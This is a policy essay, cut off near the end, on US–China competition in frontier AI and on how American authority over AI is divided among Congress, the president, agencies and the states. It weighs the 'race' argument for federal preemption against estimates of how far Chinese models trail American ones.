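# Geopolitical Competition in Frontier AI and Who Should Set National AI Policy

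## The fear of losing the lead, and who holds authority over AI in the United States

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence and no single body in charge of it. Congress, the president, federal agencies, the states, local governments and the courts each hold some of the authority, and since 2025 they have fought over how to divide it. Much of the fight is about China. American companies make most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many officials fear that Chinese developers will catch up. They often conclude from this that the national government should make AI policy instead of the states, or the president instead of Congress, or a security agency instead of a civilian one. That conclusion doesn't follow from the fear alone, even if the fear is justified, because a country in a close race may already have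 the right people making its rules.

On November 18, 2025, President Donald Trump asked Congress in a Truth Social post for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" ("patchwork" is the critics' word for state AI laws that differ from one another). Otherwise, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that he suggested putting the measure in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that nearly always passes, or in a separate bill. Congress left it out of the defense bill, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy*. A supporter writing in The American Conservative thought the post was the best argument anyone had made for a uniform national policy.

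In the post, which the White House reprinted in its *Fact Sheet: President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump also complained that state overregulation threatened an investment boom and that some states wanted to embed "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI models. Neither complaint concerns China, and either could be a reason to want a single national standard, so evidence against the China argument would leave the rest of the case for national rules largely intact.

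### The race argument in four premises

The race argument is the claim that a country must arrange its AI policy, or the power to make that policy, so that a rival does not catch up. As an argument for moving authority, it needs four premises:

1. The lead matters for national security.
2. The country can lose it.
3. The disputed rules, or the body that now makes them, slow the country enough to matter.
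4. Moving authority to another body removes the delay at an acceptable cost.

Premise 1 has wide support. The co-chairs of a commission at the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, called AI the defining technology of the era and wrote that the consequences of failing to lead are as great as the opportunity. But the premise also requires that being some months ahead makes a country safer than being level, which is harder to show than AI's importance. Premise 2 depends partly on how we measure the lead, meaning how far one country's best AI is ahead of a rival's. The lead can look different in months, test scores, computing power or use. Trump's use of "easily" implies that the lead is thin.

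Most of the domestic argument is about premise 3. The White House says that varying state laws raise compliance costs and put American companies under restrictions that foreign competitors do not face, and it counts over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. But most bills die, so their number is a poor measure of burden. In 2025, 38 states passed about 100 AI measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*. Many such laws do not apply to AI developers. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the 107 laws that 41 states passed in 2024 and found that most were narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, 17 had regulated AI in political advertising, and 16 had set up bodies to study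 the technology. Only Colorado had placed extensive duties on developers. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) also found no significant burden from the state laws then in effect, though he thought the worry about future overregulation was legitimate. These assessments came before SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, took effect, and they reflect the situation in 2025.

The writer in Reason, who favors a national standard, argues instead that large companies with big legal departments can cope with fifty sets of rules but startups without much capital cannot, which hurts the economy and national security. That may well be right about startups, but it is a problem for the race argument, because the companies with the most capable models are mostly the ones that can afford the lawyers. A supporter would have to add that the country's future lead depends partly on today's startups.

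Premise 3 also conflates two distinct claims. If a particular rule is slowing AI development, the obvious remedy is for the legislature that wrote it to repeal or amend it. Moving authority to a different decision-maker makes sense only if the current one will keep writing bad rules, or if many decision-makers write rules that are reasonable individually but unworkable together, which is the patchwork complaint.

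As for premise 4, a new decision-maker could be slower than the old one, and the change has other drawbacks. Opponents of preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) usually fear losing room for policy experiments, the closer accountability of state and local government, and state lawsuits that compensate injured people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the research staff of Congress. Supporters point to the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies.

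### Who can make AI policy

Congress has the widest power over AI but has used little of it. As of April 2026 it had passed targeted AI provisions but no statute creating broad authority to regulate the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service summary in The Weaker Party's *From CRS* (2026). Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts its laws above those of the states. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) points out that it is the only branch that can preempt state law broadly. But bills are hard to pass. Most need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which in late 2025 meant winning over seven Democrats, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described Congress in June 2026 as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections. A proposal to move authority from the states to Congress can therefore,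 in practice, give it to the president or leave nobody exercising it.

The president can use executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies, to have the Justice Department sue a state or the Commerce Department review grants, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state law or an act of Congress. Two Supreme Court rulings in 2026 changed the limits of presidential power. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, the Court held 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The case arose from Trump's firing of an FTC commissioner without cause, and the ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long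 considered independent* (2026) reported. Before the ruling, Congress could have kept AI rulemaking at some distance from the White House by assigning it to a commission like the FTC, but that option is now much weaker.

In the other ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held on February 20 that a statute on economic emergencies does not authorize the president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). Together, the rulings give the president firmer control over the people who run agencies without enlarging the powers Congress has given those agencies.

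Agencies need statutory authority to act, and several base their AI work on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The list below draws mostly on *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide by Horizon, which places technical staff in federal offices.

| Federal body | Part in AI policy, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Administers export controls, including licenses to sell advanced AI chips abroad |
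| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| National Security Agency (part of the Department of War) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their hacking ability |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Defends civilian federal networks and issues binding instructions to other agencies |
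| Department of War | Buys military AI and writes the rules for autonomous weapons |
| Department of Energy | Runs supercomputers and laboratories that can do classified testing |
| Federal Trade Commission | Polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies |

The division of authority is unstable, and power can shift a long way within the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before Horizon published its guide, but it became central after Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the Treasury secretary.

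States, unlike the federal government, have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, known as the police power. Bullock's rule of thumb is that states have the strongest claim on local matters of health and safety, and the federal government on interstate commerce and national security. By that rule, developing a frontier model looks mostly like a federal matter, and using one to screen tenants in Denver looks mostly like a state one. Even the White House acknowledged in its 2026 framework for AI legislation that states keep "traditional police powers", as Just Security's *Beware AI Preemption Trap* notes. Cities and counties get their powers from their states. The most relevant is zoning, which can decide where a data center goes.

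Courts are slow to settle disputes over the boundary between state and federal authority. Jung observes that a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time, and that the plaintiff must prove the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption cases raise two questions: how a court can tell that Congress meant to displace state law, and how much of it goes.

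Congress sometimes states in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services". Bullock points out that the act left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licenses.

Preemption is implied when a court infers it from what a federal law does. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbade those with less than 8 percent, no seller could obey both, and federal law would override the state's even if Congress had never mentioned the states. Courts also infer preemption when federal rules fill a whole field, as they do in nuclear safety. Nuclear power is a useful comparison for AI because few civilian technologies are closer to national security. The federal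 government began with a monopoly on nuclear technology, but Congress let private companies own plants from 1954 and widened the states' role in 1959. When California later refused to allow new plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, two utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate anything nuclear. The Court upheld the law because California's reasons were economic and Congress had reserved only the regulation of radiation safety.

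The second question is whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. Floor preemption overrides weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in place. The federal minimum wage works this way, since states may set a higher one. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a federal floor for AI. Ceiling preemption overrides the more protective state rules as well. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Within a month of the requirement taking effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state rules and replaced them with a much weaker national standard.

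People who cite the AI race nearly always want a federal ceiling, a standard that states cannot exceed. A floor would do little for a company that complains of fifty different regimes, because every state could still add requirements. But Congress has sometimes chosen arrangements in between. States may enforce the federal rules on nutrition labels but may not change them. On car emissions, Congress overrode state standards but let California seek a waiver, and carmakers adapted to two sets of rules.

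A moratorium, a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years, is stranger because it can displace state rules without replacing them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically paired preemption of state technology laws with a federal rule, and they note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate without some federal scheme that regulates private conduct. They found three main purposes behind past preemption: to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to restrain a state whose rules would bind everyone else, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security. Staying ahead of a foreign rival is not among them, though the race argument overlaps with the first and third. They think federal rules are better suited to the development of AI models than to AI's many local uses.

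### The president acting alone

When Congress stalls, presidents tend to act without it, and the leading case on how far they may go is *Youngstown* (1952). During the Korean War a labor dispute threatened to stop steel production, and President Truman ordered his government to take over the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion that courts have relied on ever since. Undefined presidential powers, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential acts into three categories, here following the summary in Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)*:

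- Congress has authorized the act. The president's power is then at its greatest. Licensing chip exports under an export-control statute belongs here.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain. A request that AI developers show the government their models before release, with no statute on the subject, probably belongs here.
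- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its weakest. If Congress banned the sale of a certain chip to China and the president licensed it anyway, he would be here.

The hard cases depend on how courts interpret Congress's silence. In 1947 Congress considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and declined, and several justices in *Youngstown* counted that against Truman. By the same reasoning, a vote in Congress against blocking state AI laws could weaken the legal case of a president who then tried to block them himself. The counterargument is that a president already has the power to order federal lawyers to bring lawsuits. Either way, urgency alone did not give Truman the authority he claimed, and he lost despite an actual war and a threatened shortage.

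### From the 2021 commission to the AI Action Plan

The argument is older than the fight over state laws. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, published its final report. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some, took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, and wrote that America "must win the AI competition". They also wrote that "AI strategy starts in the White House" and argued that the country now needed a Technology Competitiveness Council, much as it had built a National Security Council after the Second World War. The vice president would lead it, according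 to HSToday, and it would write a national technology strategy and oversee the work.

The commissioners thought America was held back by a shortage of skilled people in government, dependence on foreign chip factories, and too little spending. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing. The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* described the government as "not organizing or investing to win". Schmidt and Work did not mention state laws in their letter. Their council would have coordinated federal agencies and taken no authority from the states, and the commission wanted Congress as a partner because Congress would have to pay.

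The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025, weeks after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. On the opening page of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it "a national security imperative" to achieve unchallenged technological dominance. The administration now saw red tape and limited electricity as the obstacles. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it wrote that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy "whether at the state or Federal level", and that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funds, and told the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

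The administration wrote in the plan that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". But four months later, Trump was asking for one federal standard to replace all fifty state regimes.

China remained the rival between 2021 and 2025, but the supposed bottleneck changed from talent, chips and money to regulation and power supply. Both diagnoses may be partly right. Fear of China is equally consistent with either, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, and premise 3 needs its own evidence.

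### National security framing

Trump's phrase about an imperative is a clear example of national security framing, which presents a policy question as one of national safety and so favors speed, secrecy and executive control. International relations scholars explain how this works with a theory called securitization, which Max (2025) applies to advanced AI in *High vs. Low AGI*. According to the theory, calling something an existential threat is a political act, and an audience that accepts the description also accepts emergency measures outside the normal regulatory channels. Max associates the security side of AI with concentrated decision-making, administrative secrecy and accountability upward to the state, and commercial AI with accountability to regulators and the public. The account is theoretical and includes no measurements, and other scholars criticize the framing itself.

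Authority over AI tends to shift toward the executive branch even when everyone acts in good faith. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, while a bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. The intelligence agencies that know most about a foreign threat work for the president. Congress also long ago gave executive departments security powers such as export controls and military purchasing, so when officials describe a problem as a security problem, those departments can handle it without a new law. Axios found in June 2026 that export controls, voluntary testing frameworks and procurement guidelines were becoming the building blocks of what it called a "shadow AI policy".

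Secrecy makes the shift harder to check. Under an executive order that Trump signed that month, agencies measure the hacking ability of frontier models against a classified benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the public will not see the results and that the order does not require an unclassified summary to Congress. The framework for sharing models is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, which Trump created without explicit authority from Congress.

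Members of Congress have also cited the rivalry with China to argue for tighter limits on the president's power to approve chip sales. And when Trump tied preemption to the race in November 2025, Republican Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy still opposed putting it in the defense bill. Reason reported that they regarded it as federal overreach.

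## How China competes by law and resources, and how large the American lead is

Some of what American officials object to in China's AI industry is already illegal. Stealing a company's trade secrets is a federal crime, and shipping a restricted chip to China without a license breaks export law. If either becomes more common, the government can hire more investigators and inspectors, and the Justice and Commerce Departments already have the authority to use them.

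Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a harder case. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Developers therefore usually complain of a breach of their terms of service instead. A contract claim is of little use against a company in Beijing, so there may be a gap in the law.

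Most Chinese competition breaks no American law. China is free to build power stations, subsidize its chipmakers and let its companies give models away. To respond, the United States has to make new policy, which raises the question of who decides. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that came close to the best American ones. Within a week the White House hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Prosecutors could not have produced such a ban by enforcing existing law more strictly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by that weekend, @IT reported.

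### Money, power, chips and open models

According to RedMonk, China's leaders want AI supremacy by 2030 and treat open-weight models as a way to achieve it. The state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. The fund is small by the industry's standards. Z.ai alone was valued at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion that July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

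Planning may matter more than the fund, because ministries, provinces and state banks take their priorities from five-year plans. In its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for using AI throughout the economy. Two months earlier the State Council, China's cabinet, had set a target of over 90 percent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2030, which China could reach without having the world's best model.

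Electricity is the resource in which China is furthest ahead. According to official statistics, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 and the United States about 4,300. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes why this gap could matter even to a country with better chips. In its model, a country's AI power grows until one input (chips, electricity, water or skilled workers) runs short, after which more of the others helps little. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to calculate how much extra electricity would make up for worse chips.

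China is behind in chips and can legally get advanced American ones only under US license, but its own are improving. Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. Kimi K3, a later model, may have needed American hardware. The White House accused its developer, Moonshot, of using banned Nvidia chips and of training on an Anthropic model's answers, Inc. Russia reported. If the accusation is true, the strongest Chinese model of the summer was built by both lawful and unlawful means, and its rank alone can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

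Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which raises a different legal question from buying the chips. Beijing evidently expects them to keep using foreign sites. In October 2026 its Commerce Ministry promised automatic export licenses for computing centers they build and run overseas, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the Party newspaper Global Times.

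Skilled people take years to train, and Clancy and Naugle note that a country can recruit them from its rivals. China can also draw on its own strong universities. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, founded Z.ai.

China uses export law to gain leverage from its control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. On October 9, 2025, its Commerce Ministry announced export controls covering rare earths, semiconductors and lithium batteries. For the first time, the ministry required foreign companies to get a Chinese license to ship certain rare earths between two countries outside China (White & Case, *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*). Beijing suspended the controls after trade talks in Malaysia but kept the legal framework, and the law firm Pillsbury (2025) warned clients that the controls might return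 in 2026.

Chinese developers began releasing open-weight models partly in response to American policy. According to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues in *Beyond DeepSeek*, these developers faced new US chip controls in October 2022 and ChatGPT in November, and open-weight models soon became central to their efforts. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the companies gave up revenue in exchange for trust, recognition and users worldwide. By December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family in the world, though several organizations told Understanding AI for *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) that branding or compliance concerns kept them from using Chinese models.

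### Who makes AI policy in China, and what the rules require

The Party leadership sets the direction, and the State Council turns it into instructions for the ministries. Several bodies below them share authority. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also the office of a Party commission, regulates online content and the AI services that produce it. The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy. The Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, writes the catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export license, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry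 led the private talks on AI exports that officials began in June 2026, and that the National Development and Reform Commission took part.

Local governments in China also make AI policy. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed their own AI regulations in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. Local officials have a role in export control as well. When ByteDance sought permission in 2020 to export the technology behind TikTok, it applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau. The central government can overrule a province far more easily than Washington can overrule a state, so the resemblance to American federalism is limited. Still, Chinese companies deal with several ministries and a local government, which matters to any argument that the United States should centralize AI policy because China has.

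China has had binding national rules on AI for years. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment of generative services that could also sway public opinion, and require their output to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

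Most recently, on October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The core technology of a large model would need a license if the model was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's leading models. Many American bills use the same computing threshold. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that companies could still sell access to a covered model through a website or programming interface, and that open-source releases would get automatic licenses.

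The draft is not yet law, but its requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical systems and keep AI under human control. According to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the limits on very large models are likely to hamper development, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If so, Beijing is willing to slow its companies somewhat for the sake of control.

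Chinese developers moved much closer to the frontier after the 2023 rules took effect, which counts against the claim that a country that regulates AI will lose the race. This is decent evidence that rules on AI services are compatible with fast progress, but little evidence about rules on the development of frontier models, because the 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China and so do little to restrict training. We also don't know how fast the same companies would have moved without the measures. And Americans who want one national standard can point out that China's main rules are national.

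### Counting the months

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, starts from the day an open-weight model's weights became public and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten the open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first. The leader by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

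Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) compares models on an index built from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is fairly lenient to open-weight models, because a closed model with a slightly higher score can still count as equal. The gap also averaged 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

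CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, runs its own evaluations, including some private tests. It combines the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It has used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in an evaluation published in the spring (CAISI, 2026), and on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead compared the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's work and notes that Mozilla advocates for open models.

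| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 64 days at the weights' release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
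| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking ability | About 4 months |

Only the CAISI figures compare China with the United States directly. The others compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. This could overstate the American lead, because Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed and the best Chinese model at a given time may not be in the comparison. It could also understate the lead, because American developers hold models back as well. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may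 have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Experts disagreed about how much of the American lead remained after Kimi K3 came out. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap was out of date. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, and more likely six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice.

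British and American government testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks on writing exploits for a browser component, the best US models gained full control of the target in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Chris McGuire interpreted the assessment as showing a lag of about six months in hacking ability.

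### Two measures of the same models

The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 disagree even about whether the American lead grew between spring and June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures a model's lag from the release of the earliest closed model with the same score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2, released later, 3.4 months behind, which means the lead grew. CAISI put the same two models about eight and six months behind, which means it shrank.

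Part of the explanation is in CAISI's software engineering results. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test made from real bug reports, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. CAISI's scale is based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a tenfold difference in odds equals 400 points. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test, a gap of roughly 60 points (400 × log₁₀(1.4)), and about 5 times on the private one, a gap of roughly 280. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, the two models scored 98.6 and 100 percent. Those problems were too easy to separate the models, and an average that includes many such tests will make the trailing model look closer than it is.

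One possible reason GLM-5.2 looks so much weaker on the private test is that public questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to tests they know everyone will check. But rewriting a whole program is also a different skill from fixing a bug, and GLM-5.2 may just be worse at it. Other data suggest that keeping tests private matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

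Something similar happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the Intelligence Index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all models on one test of work in a computer terminal, but it scored 37 percent on a set of very hard expert questions, compared with 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The new index also contains different tasks, so keeping questions or answers private can't explain the whole change.

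The private tests deserve more weight in judging who would do better at unfamiliar work. CAISI has some interest in the answer, since a statement from NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presenting CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also tested the US models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores may overstate what ordinary users can get from them. But independent analyses support the same conclusion, and Raschka's figure of three months is probably near the low end of the plausible range for late 2026.

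### Computing power and use

The American lead looks largest in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset as of March 2025, and China about 15 percent. The paper estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and much has been built since, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to the American lead in late 2026. It also counts machines by location, which leaves the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad out of China's share.

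Adoption shows almost the opposite pattern, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. Chinese models' share of companies' use there, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models process), rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026, @IT reported. In August, seven of the ten most used models were Chinese-built. Price is an obvious reason, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1, according to list prices in Inc. Russia. But OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and token counts don't measure revenue. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware, though that was before most of the Chinese growth.

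### Can the lead be lost?

The American lead is only months long, so losing it is a realistic possibility. Raschka puts the lag of three Chinese flagship models at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would start 0.8 doublings behind and catch up in about 11 months, around the summer of 2027. That extrapolation is unreliable because it rests on a short run of data, and because following is easier than leading when the follower can study or distill what the leader has released. A company can therefore stay three months behind for years. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, but Meta did not go on to overtake the closed models.

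Delay matters more when the lead is short. A rule that held back every American release by 30 days would use up about a third of a 93-day lead, but only an eighth of an eight-month one. A rule that added paperwork without delaying releases would use up none of the lead. Measuring the lead in time can also mislead, because the figure can change without anyone doing better or worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in the 29 days after its release only because time passed.

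The American lead in computing power would be harder to lose quickly, since chip factories and data centers take years to build. That lead depends much more on chip exports, Chinese manufacturing and electricity than on whether a state requires AI developers to publish safety plans. Chinese models are already used more than American ones in one visible market, but they won there by being cheap and downloadable, and displacing American state laws seems unlikely to reverse that. The United States also trails China in open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, about three months further behind than China's Kimi.

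Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the story that China is bound to catch up is popular because it is simple. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts more investment. He adds that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". On this view, a country can be ahead in one market and behind in another for a long time, with no final point at which one side wins.

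Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, which depends on whether a country has the newest generation of aircraft, how many it can field, and whether it can build them without foreign help. They would count a country's computing capacity and frontier models, and ask how much of each it controls itself. The months-behind figure measures only how far behind a country's best models are.

Some dangers arise as soon as any model is capable enough, whoever made it. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models completed it in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. But Moonshot has published the weights, so anyone can download them despite the American lead of several months on the same test. That lead does give American defenders time to find and fix their own weaknesses with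 a better model.

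## The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. They put the ban in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda. According to Privacy Daily (2025), the wording came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House's AI task force. Obernolte said Congress had to get its "act together" and regulate AI in interstate commerce. But section 43201 contained no federal rules for AI developers or users. Apart from the ban, it only gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize government computer systems.

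### What the House text would have barred

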